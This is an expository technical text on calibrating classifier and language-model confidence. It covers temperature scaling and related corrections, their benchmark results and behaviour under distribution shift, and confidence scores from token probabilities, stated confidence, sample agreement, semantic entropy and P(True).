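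To find $T$, the developer runs the frozen network once on the held-out examples and stores the logits $\mathbf{z}_i$ and the true classes $y_i$. A standard optimiser then finds the temperature with the lowest average log loss:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\big[\text{softmax}(\mathbf{z}_i/T)\big]_{y_i}.$$

After fitting $\hat{T}$, the system divides the logits of every new input by it before applying the softmax. Guo and colleagues report that the fit takes a fraction of a second.

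Suppose a model with two classes always scores its chosen class 3 logits above the other, which gives a confidence of 0.95, but the model is right only 80% of the time. The temperature that minimizes log loss lowers the confidence to 0.80. This requires $3/T = \ln 4$, so $T$ is about 2.16, and the log loss falls from 0.65 to 0.50.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the log loss is convex in $1/T$, so an optimiser fitting the temperature $T$ cannot get stuck in a false minimum. If the model gets at least one held-out example wrong, there is exactly one best temperature. At that temperature, the observed log loss equals the loss expected if the corrected probabilities were true.

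Fitting the temperature fails if the model gets every held-out example right, which can easily happen with a small sample. More confidence then always lowers the loss, so the best temperature $T$ goes to zero and the recalibrated model becomes completely certain. The same effect drives overconfidence during training. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either requiring $T$ to be at least 1 or adding a mild penalty, such as a form of Laplace smoothing, that keeps $T$ away from zero.

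Clarté and colleagues instead choose the $T$ that makes the average confidence on the held-out set equal the accuracy. In the example above, this also gives 2.16. On eight combinations of image classifier and dataset, the two methods gave similar temperatures, all above 1. For one classifier on CIFAR-100, which had an ECE of 19.9% before recalibration, minimizing log loss gave a temperature of 2.14 and an ECE of 5.3%, while matching confidence to accuracy gave a temperature of 2.28 and an ECE of 4.8%.

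A developer who can see the probabilities but not the logits can still use temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the sum of these powers gives the same result as dividing the logits by $T$. In the three-class example, where $T = 2$, dividing the square root of each original probability by the sum of the square roots again gives a top probability of 0.67.

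The sampling temperature of a language model uses the same formula, but a user sets it by hand to control how varied the text is. For a single prediction, a higher temperature always spreads the probability more evenly unless the classes are already tied, but it can make a whole text less varied. This happens in a two-token toy model by Mattei and Loureiro, because raising the temperature makes a particular first token more likely, and the token after it is almost always the same.

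### What the 2017 comparison found

Guo and colleagues tested the corrections on 19 combinations of network and dataset, 15 with images and four with text. These are some of the results, as ECE in per cent with 15 equal-width bins:

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning | Isotonic | Bayesian binning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
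| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 5.46 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), DenseNet-161 | 6.28 | 1.99 | 2.24 | No convergence | 4.52 | 5.18 | 3.51 |
| Stanford Cars (196 classes), ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | 1.74 | 4.29 | 1.84 |
| Film reviews (5 classes), TreeLSTM | 6.71 | 2.56 | 2.98 | 2.39 | 2.09 | 1.65 | 2.61 |
| Reuters news (8 classes), DAN | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0.97 |

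Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image tests. It did not have the lowest in any of the four text tests, but it was usually close to the best.

A recalibration method can improve ECE while making a classifier less accurate. On Stanford Cars, histogram binning had the lowest ECE, but it changed some of the predicted classes, which raised the test error from 14.3% to 16.2%. The log loss also rose, from 0.55 to 0.80. Temperature scaling left the error unchanged and lowered the log loss to 0.53. On ImageNet, histogram binning improved DenseNet-161's ECE but more than doubled its test error, from 22.6% to 48.3%.

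On Reuters, only vector scaling improved the ECE. The network was already well calibrated, and the test set had 2,189 documents, too few to reliably measure differences of a fraction of a point. Guo and colleagues suggest that this network may not have needed any correction.

### Why one number was enough

Vector scaling could have given each class its own multiplier, but the fitted multipliers were nearly all the same, so it was in effect temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues conclude that the miscalibration was "intrinsically low dimensional". This fits their explanation that late training mostly scales up all the logits together, since dividing them all by one number should then undo most of the miscalibration.

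The amount of held-out data relative to the number of parameters also mattered. For CIFAR-100, matrix scaling had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images and overfitted, raising the ResNet's test error from 27.8% to 38.8%. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it had only 110 parameters to fit to the same number of images, and the ResNet's ECE fell from 4.6% to 1.0%, close to temperature scaling's 0.83%.

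Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the predicted class. They still regard it as an open question why temperature scaling works so well, because the ideal correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple cases. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) gives a two-class example in which a straight-line correction of the logit, like Platt's, is the right form only if the logits have the same variance in both classes. Otherwise, the correction needs a squared term.

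A single temperature can't correct overconfidence in some answers and underconfidence in others. The model described earlier gave half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and half 0.7, and was right 80% of the time in both groups. If each question has two options, the best temperature is about 1.25. It lowers 0.9 to 0.85, which is closer to the actual accuracy, but it also lowers 0.7 to 0.66, which is further away. The ECE falls only from 0.10 to 0.095.

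### A temperature can change the ranking

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within each input, but with three or more classes it can change how the inputs rank by confidence. With two classes that ranking stays the same, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number keeps the gaps in order. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes the two-class correction as a strictly increasing map.

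| Logits | Top probability at $T = 1$ | Top probability at $T = 4$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40, 36, 0 | 0.982 | 0.731 |
| 5.6, 0, 0 | 0.993 | 0.670 |

For the first input, the second-ranked class is 4 logits behind the top class, and the third is too far behind to matter at either temperature. For the second input, the other two classes are each 5.6 logits behind the top class. At $T = 1$, those two together have almost no probability. At $T = 4$, the gaps shrink to 1 for the first input and 1.4 for the second, and the second input's two lower classes together have more probability than the first input's second-ranked class.

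A fitted temperature can change AUROC and which questions a system answers at a given coverage. Anyone who recalibrates a multiple-choice model and then lets it abstain should measure selective risk again with the corrected scores.

### Newer networks and newer corrections

The 2017 findings suggested that networks would become worse calibrated as they grew larger and more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no such general trend. Two recent designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among both the best calibrated and the most accurate. Neither uses convolution, which LeNet and ResNet use to scan an image for local patterns.

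In most model families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images. The amount of training data explained little of the difference in calibration. When Minderer and colleagues increased the pretraining set of one ResNet-based model from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling stayed at 0.0185. They think the architecture matters more, though they didn't isolate which part of it. They also warn that changing the number of bins can reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and ECE, because noise inflates the ECE of less accurate models more.

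Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three newer image models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, so requiring $T$ to be at least 1 as a safeguard would block the correction. The results differed on medical images, where convolutional networks were the best calibrated on all four datasets. Developers have to measure whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, because they can't infer this from its age or accuracy.

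More flexible corrections have also improved since 2017. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of them in nearly 2,000 experiments on images and tabular data. It ranked methods by how much they improved the Brier score, which penalizes a method for destroying useful information. Smooth corrections did better than binning on this measure. Several binning methods had good ECE but made the Brier score worse than it was without correction, much as histogram binning had worsened log loss on Stanford Cars.

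For problems with more than two classes, the best method on average was structured matrix scaling. It fits as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling, but penalises complicated corrections by an amount that depends on the number of classes and examples. On image data it beat the other methods about 95% of the time. Ordinary matrix scaling still overfitted and was hardly better than temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues were right that fitting thousands of parameters risks overfitting, but good penalties can largely control that risk. None of these experiments used language models.

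### When the new data are different

A fitted temperature depends on how far confidence was from accuracy on the held-out examples. In the hand-worked case, the model led by 3 logits and was right 80% of the time, so the right temperature was 2.16. If the questions get harder and accuracy falls to 60% while the logits stay the same, the corrected confidence remains 80%. The right temperature would then be 7.4, but finding it would require new labels.

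*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) tested calibration on images distorted in 16 ways at five strengths. With a temperature fitted on clean images, ECE stayed low under mild distortion but rose considerably as the distortion became stronger. Temperature scaling was still better than no correction on the two main image datasets. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, did better under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

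Temperature scaling sometimes made confidence estimates worse. Ovadia and colleagues predicted whether people would click on ads, then replaced some of the input values at random. On the altered data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Hekler and colleagues found a similar effect with EVA, one of the underconfident models. At the two strongest levels of image corruption, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction. The scaling had raised EVA's confidence to match its accuracy on clean images, but corruption lowered that accuracy, so the original, lower confidence was closer to its accuracy on the corrupted images.

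Real changes in the data cause similar trouble to these artificial distortions. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied eight tasks with shifts such as medical images coming from a different scanner or wildlife photographs from a different place. Methods designed for such shifts weren't clearly better than simple ones. Single models benefited most from adding unrelated pictures of textures to the held-out set, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images. Temperature scaling with these extra pictures was the most consistent method across the datasets, though it often made calibration worse on data like the original. For ensembles, the extra pictures often did harm even on the shifted data, and fitting an ordinary temperature to each network before averaging worked better.

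A language model answers questions on many subjects, so distribution shift is normal. According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a fitted temperature is highly specific to its dataset, and each new dataset needs its own.

### Choosing a method

The choice of recalibration method depends mainly on how many labelled examples are available for each parameter, and on whether those examples resemble the questions the system will face.

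With about a hundred examples, even a single temperature is uncertain. In the hand-worked case, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about four percentage points, and the fitted temperature could easily be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.6. With 2,500 examples, the likely range narrows to 2.1 to 2.2. A small sample is still enough to correct severe overconfidence, but not to fit more than one or two parameters. If the model is already close to calibrated, it may be better not to recalibrate it.

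Language models often give a single confidence score for an answer that is either right or wrong. Calibrating this score is a two-class problem, and Platt scaling is a good default for a few hundred examples. If a model gives its answers a confidence of 0.9 and only 30% are right, a temperature applied to that score can't bring it below 0.5, but Platt scaling can because it has a shift parameter. Two closely related methods also did well in the two-class experiments of Berta and colleagues. With several thousand examples, a spline, which is a smooth curve made of joined pieces, is a reasonable alternative that can fit more complicated errors.

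For a classifier with many classes, temperature scaling is the safest choice when there are few examples per class, or when the predicted class must not change. With thousands of examples, structured matrix scaling is worth comparing with temperature scaling by Brier score or log loss on separate data. If the questions have changed, fitting a new temperature to a few hundred fresh labels is likely to help more than fitting a complicated correction to the old ones.

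## Obtaining a confidence score from a language model's outputs

A language model that generates free text has no fixed list of classes, and it spreads the probability of one answer, such as Paris, over many wordings. The probability of a reply also shrinks with its length. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token reply has a probability of 0.36 and a 200-token reply about 0.00004, even if both are right. A paragraph may also mix true and false claims, so there is no single right-or-wrong outcome to compare with a confidence score.

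Researchers mostly use one of these scores, or a mixture of them:

| Score | How to get it | Access needed | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | Multiply or average the probabilities of the reply's tokens | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number, or a phrase such as "highly likely" | Text only | A few tokens |
| Agreement | Sample several replies and compare their meanings | Text only | A full reply per sample, plus the comparisons |

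### Token probabilities

For a reply $s$ of $N$ tokens to a question $x$, the probability of the whole reply and its length-normalised version are

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x), \qquad \bar{P}(s \mid x) = P(s \mid x)^{1/N},$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. The normalised version is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it is 0.95 for both replies above. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this normalisation but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

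Averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a reply has six filler tokens with a probability of 0.99 each and one token, the name that answers the question, with a probability of 0.5. The product is 0.47, which is about right, but the geometric mean is 0.90. Long reasoning contains a lot of filler, and *Confidence over Time* (2026) attributes much of its miscalibration to the mixing of meaningful and auxiliary tokens.

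The evidence on whether to normalise for length is mixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers. But *TokUR* (2025) found that, for long maths answers on three datasets, normalising lowered the AUROC of likelihood scores, and answer length alone was a competitive score. Santilli and colleagues traced a similar result to graders that mark down long replies, but that explanation is unlikely here because a program can check most maths answers exactly. Models may instead write more on problems they can't solve.

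A more basic weakness is that a token's probability measures how well it continues the text, not whether the resulting claim is true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where each word fits the words around it but the claim is false.

Token probabilities can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones much better than its stated confidence does. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, showed food photographs to Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 under every kind of image damage. With strong glare, the model got 13 of 100 photographs wrong, and the AUROC was 0.91 for mean token probability and 0.69 for stated confidence. But on very dark photographs, accuracy fell from 99% to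 22% while mean token probability fell by only 0.06, and the AUROC for mean token probability dropped to 0.62.

### Confidence stated in the reply

Asking a model to state its confidence works even when the developer hides the token probabilities, and the stated figure applies to the answer's meaning instead of its wording. But models tend to repeat a few high, round numbers. When Xiong and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4, most of the figures were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. GPT-4's average AUROC over eight datasets was 0.627. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning stated 100% confidence every time and got 93.6% right. Its ECE was fairly low, at 0.064, but the scores couldn't rank any answer above another because they were all the same.

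Newer models do better, though unevenly. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models in a preregistered study. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on hard question sets and mostly underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also found in people. Confidence that varies only weakly with difficulty will produce this pattern.

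Their own test, LifeEval, avoids grading errors. A model guesses the age at which a person of a given sex and current age will die, then states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering, guessed hardly better than ordinary chat models (54.2% against 52.8%), but their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The two groups also differ in size and developer, but a similar gap appeared between two models from one company, DeepSeek-R1 (0.031) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.124).

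In *ConfidenceBench*, a harder test of stated confidence, fifteen models from 2025 and early 2026 answered 200 unpublished four-option questions written by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026). Some questions were nearly impossible, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five of the models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103.

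A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as Gemini, but got only 70.5% of the answers right, compared with Gemini's 82.7%. Relative to a baseline that always states the overall accuracy as its confidence, the volunteer's skill score is about 0.50 and Gemini's is about 0.28. The volunteer's confidence therefore carried considerably more information about which answers were right than Gemini's did, although one person is weak evidence of how well humans do in general.

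Asking a model for a numerical confidence score can also affect its answer. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that the wording of the request can change a model's mathematical reasoning and make the model less accurate or more overconfident.

### Agreement among samples

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the Suez Canal opened, with a sampling temperature high enough for the replies to vary. Six replies amount to 1869, three to 1859 and one to 1879, each in its own wording. The confidence in 1869 is the share of samples that give it:

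$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\text{reply } i \text{ has the same meaning as the chosen answer}\} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.6.$$

Semantic entropy measures how widely the replies spread over meanings. With $p_c$ as the probability of meaning $c$,

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The entropy would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and 2.30 nats if they gave ten different years. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded replies would have an entropy of 2.30 nats even if they all meant 1869.

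Each answer to a question has its own share, but the entropy is computed over all the answers together. If the system shows the user a reply from the 1859 group, its share is 0.3 but the entropy is still 0.90. If the other four replies had named four different years, the share of the top answer would still be 0.6, but the entropy would be 1.23. Only the share is on a probability scale, and with ten samples it is a rough estimate of the model's probability of giving that answer. If the true probability of answering 1869 is 0.6, the observed share will typically be off by about 0.15.

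Farquhar and colleagues put two replies in the same group if GPT-3.5 judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. They compare each new reply with one member of every existing group and start a new group if none matches. In their main version, the probability of a meaning is the sum of the length-normalised probabilities of the replies in its group, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the meanings add up to 1. A discrete version counts replies instead, as in the Suez example, and performs about as well.

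They tested the method with ten samples per question on 30 combinations of model and dataset, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC for predicting whether an answer was right was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the ungrouped strings, so grouping by meaning added about 0.10. P(True), the probability the model gives to the statement that its answer is correct, reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on hidden states reached 0.687.

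The grouping can also be too fine. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The judge put these in separate groups, so the entropy was high even though the replies didn't conflict.

For longer text, the method has to work claim by claim. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 generated three new answers to each question. Each claim's score was the average entropy across its questions. These scores ranked true claims above false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. The method also multiplies the computation required, because each claim needs several questions and each question needs several answers.

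### Stated confidence against agreement

Two studies from 2023 appear to disagree about which of these scores is better. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that chat models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their probabilities. But they couldn't read token probabilities from most of the models, so they estimated them by sampling ten replies and taking the share of the most common answer. Their comparison is therefore really between stated confidence and agreement. These are the ECE values for GPT-4:

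| Dataset | Agreement of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

For the last column, the model gave four guesses, each with a probability, and the most probable guess counted as its answer. Considering alternatives also reduces overconfidence in people. On TriviaQA and SciQ, however, all three scores ranked the answers about equally well.

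Xiong and colleagues found that agreement between samples worked better than stated confidence, mainly because they also measured how well each score ranked correct answers above wrong ones. For GPT-3.5 on five reasoning datasets, stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning had an average AUROC of 0.564, compared with 0.730 for agreement among five samples. The gain was largest on GSM8K, from 0.548 to 0.927, and much smaller on professional law, from 0.522 to 0.656. Asking for several guesses in one reply gave an ECE of 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 for agreement, but an AUROC of only 0.652. Both studies fit the view that a better prompt mostly corrects the stated confidence values, while repeated sampling adds information about which answers are wrong.

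Reasoning models change this comparison, because a single reply already includes a long search through possible answers. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks. They compared stated confidence with agreement and with the plain average of the two. When there were several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over those that gave the most common answer. These are the AUROC values:

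| Subject | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

On average, two samples with both scores beat eight samples with either score alone. With two samples, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so it leaves most answers tied, and the stated confidence breaks the ties. The exact weights given to the two scores hardly mattered. Law was an exception because stated confidence there was barely better than chance (0.574 with one sample). Agreement among eight samples scored 0.668 in law, compared with 0.654 for two samples with both scores. Part of the maths average comes from a set of only 60 competition problems, so that average is less certain than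 it appears in the table.

Del and colleagues also tried having the model reread its full reasoning before giving a confidence score. This requires another long pass and was little better than asking for the score with the answer.

### Why base models can be calibrated over meanings

Agreement among sampled answers estimates how often a model gives an answer, which can differ from how often that answer is right. The two often match in base models, even though pretraining never scores the meaning of a whole reply. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for this.

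Semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely meaning. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often that meaning is right, so that it is right for 70% of the questions where the confidence is 0.7.

Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a large group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. There is a simple way to improve it. Take every string $z$ with the top meaning and change its probability to

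$$P'(z \mid x) \propto P(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau}, \qquad \tau = -0.44,$$

then leave the other strings alone and rescale everything to sum to 1. The top meaning now has a probability of 0.6, and the average log loss on the correct replies falls by 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind, with $\tau$ depending only on the semantic confidence, can lower its log loss.

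Pretraining minimises log loss, so it should already have made such an adjustment if the model could easily learn it. But a model writes one token at a time. To make all replies that answer "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probabilities of the first token, before it has written an answer. This requires predicting from the question how likely it is to answer "Paris", but not knowing whether that answer is right.

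The link between calibration and log loss has a full proof. There are only partial proofs that pretraining finds the easy improvements and that a model can easily improve its calibration if it can predict its own answers, so the argument depends heavily on the experiments.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two maths datasets and two sets of factual questions, and sampled 50 replies per question. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, whatever their size or accuracy. This was also true for maths questions that they had to answer immediately.

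Calibration on maths got worse when the same base models reasoned step by step, because a model usually can't predict its answer before it has done the working. On GSM8K they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave wrong answers, so the most common answer's share of the samples was lower than the model's accuracy. If a model gives the right answer in 60% of its samples for every question, its semantic confidence is 0.6 but its majority-vote accuracy is 100%. Many post-trained models were overconfident, and the theory doesn't guarantee calibration for models trained on rewards instead of log loss.

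Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to base models from the Qwen2.5 family and trained them to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers. The models that learned this easily were also better calibrated. The training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it to guess whether a model's agreement scores are trustworthy before labelling any data.

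The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the pretraining data. TruthfulQA collects misconceptions that people often repeat, so Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration there.

### Errors that every sample repeats

A model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. The agreement is then 1, the entropy is 0, and the token probabilities and stated confidence are likely to be high as well. Farquhar and colleagues do not intend semantic entropy to detect these errors. They use it to detect arbitrary errors, such as when a model is asked which protein a cancer drug acts on and names the right variant in some samples and a wrong one in others.

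*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats in every sampled answer stayed as frequent or became more frequent as models grew. Four types of error detector did poorly on these errors, including types that don't rely on agreement between samples. Adding information from a second model improved detection.

Recalibration only partly solves this problem. If 10% of unanimous answers are wrong, a correction fitted on labelled examples can lower the confidence of all unanimous answers to 0.9, but it can't identify which ones are wrong.

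### Which score to use

If a user can see only the model's text and request only one reply, stated confidence is the only one of these scores available. For short factual questions, asking for several guesses with probabilities improves stated confidence and takes little extra computation. Results on ConfidenceBench range from 0.103 to 0.367, which is a good reason to test the particular model on a few hundred labelled questions and to fit a correction such as Platt scaling.

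If there is enough compute to sample a second reply from a reasoning model, the best approach is probably to average the agreement between the two replies with the model's stated confidence. Further samples still help in maths but add little elsewhere. A chat model that doesn't produce long reasoning needs less compute per reply, so five to ten samples are practical. The averaged score ranks answers better than it estimates their probability of being right, so it needs recalibration before anyone reads it as a percentage.

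Token probabilities take almost no extra computation where they are available, and they suit answers of a few tokens. For sentence-length replies, they are mainly useful as part of a method that groups replies by meaning. Sampling short answers from a base model many times can give calibrated confidence scores without labels. *Probability is Not Enough* mentions BaseCal, a method that uses signals from the base model to calibrate the post-trained version.

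Developers who can train the model can also fine-tune several small add-ons for it, as Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) do in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. The system answers only if the lowest probability that any add-on gives to one answer exceeds the highest probability that any add-on gives to any other answer. On open-ended questions with a supporting passage, the method was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than semantic entropy at the same coverage. It requires the model's weights and suitable training data, and the tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

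## Asking the model whether it is right and whether it knows

Token probabilities and agreement between samples show how strongly a model favours an answer. Another method is to ask the model whether the answer is correct and use the probability it gives to "true" as a confidence score, called P(True). A related score, P(IK), short for "I know", estimates before the model writes anything how likely it is to get a question right. Kadavath and colleagues introduced both scores in a 2022 study that tested base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters.

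### Calibration on ready-made options

Kadavath and colleagues began with multiple choice, because a model that can't judge ready-made options is unlikely to judge its own answers well. They labelled the options with letters, so that the model answered with one letter and its confidence was the probability of that letter. In this format the larger models were well calibrated on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, on BIG Bench, a varied set of tasks, and even on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with five solved examples in the prompt. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full.

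A model can choose among lettered options just by comparing them. To test whether it could also tell when every listed answer was wrong, the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and calibration got much worse because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help.

Judging one option at a time worked better. For each question, the model was asked separately whether the correct answer and one random wrong option were true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on BIG Bench in this format, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

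### P(True)

The same true-or-false question can be asked about an answer the model wrote itself. Suppose the model has replied to a question about the first US president. A second prompt repeats the question, gives the reply under the label "Proposed Answer", and lists two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". It breaks off just where the model would name one of them. At that point the researcher reads the logits $z_A$ and $z_B$ for the two options and turns them into a probability:

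$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \sigma(z_A - z_B).$$

If the logit for "(A)" is 1.4 higher, P(True) is 0.80. The check needs one more pass through the model but no more writing.

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, on trivia, arithmetic, the school maths problems of GSM8K, the programming problems of HumanEval, and LAMBADA, where the model fills in a missing word in a passage. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved its calibration considerably, but had less effect on how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. Better prompts have a similar effect on stated confidence, mostly correcting its values rather than its ranking. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than the average answer, and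 this difference grew with model size.

P(True) improved further on short answers when the prompt also showed five of the model's own samples. In one example, the prompt lists the samples James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, then asks whether Monroe was the third US president. Agreement among the samples alone would give Monroe a score of 0.2, but P(True) can also use what else the model has learned about him. The gain was smaller on GSM8K and HumanEval, where each sample is a long solution.

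On HumanEval, measuring the spread of the samples worked less well as models grew. Larger models solved harder problems but often wrote several different correct programs, so a wide spread no longer meant that the model was unsure.

Judging sampled answers is harder than judging ready-made options. A random wrong option is often absurd, such as Barack Obama as the first president, but the wrong answers a model samples are ones it already rates as plausible. The model also has no explicit way to tell which words in a prompt it generated itself. However, when models judged one another's samples, those from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. Even for the smallest model, its own samples were easier to judge than those from larger models. The difficulty seems to depend more on how plausible the errors are than on which model produced them.

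### Self-checks in newer models

P(True) costs an extra pass, so it has to beat the token probabilities that come free with the answer. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, made this comparison on two multiple-choice tests with five small models. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult science questions, and the other test is TruthfulQA. One baseline adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each option, and the other averages them. The self-check then judges the answer chosen by the averaged version. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

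| | Averaged likelihood | Self-check | Summed likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge: AUROC | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| ARC-Challenge: error at 80% coverage | 0.369 | 0.271 | 0.235 |
| ARC-Challenge: error at 50% coverage | 0.362 | 0.121 | 0.148 |
| TruthfulQA: AUROC | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA: error at 80% coverage | 0.444 | 0.395 | 0.375 |
| TruthfulQA: error at 50% coverage | 0.392 | 0.351 | 0.257 |

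On ARC-Challenge, the self-check was clearly the best at ranking answers, but the summed likelihood had a lower error rate at 80% coverage because it chose different answers. The self-check ranked the answers chosen by the averaged likelihood, 60.2% of which were right. Even a perfect ranking of those answers would leave an error rate of (80 − 60.2)/80, or about 0.248, at 80% coverage. The summed likelihood's error rate was 0.235, so its answers must have been more accurate to begin with. A self-check on those answers might have beaten both methods.

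On TruthfulQA, the self-check did worse than the summed likelihood on every measure. Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood, though the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this. This explanation would fit the earlier finding that errors repeated in every sample are hard to detect, since a model that has learned a misconception uses the same misconception to check its answer.

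The other models varied widely. For TinyLlama-1.1B on TruthfulQA, the self-check had an AUROC of 0.363, so it tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. Rewording the check raised the smaller Qwen model's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620 on the same test. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which was distilled from a reasoning model, did worse with the self-check than with averaged likelihood on both tests. But it got only 27.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, about chance for four options, so scoring the options without letting it reason probably hid most of its ability.

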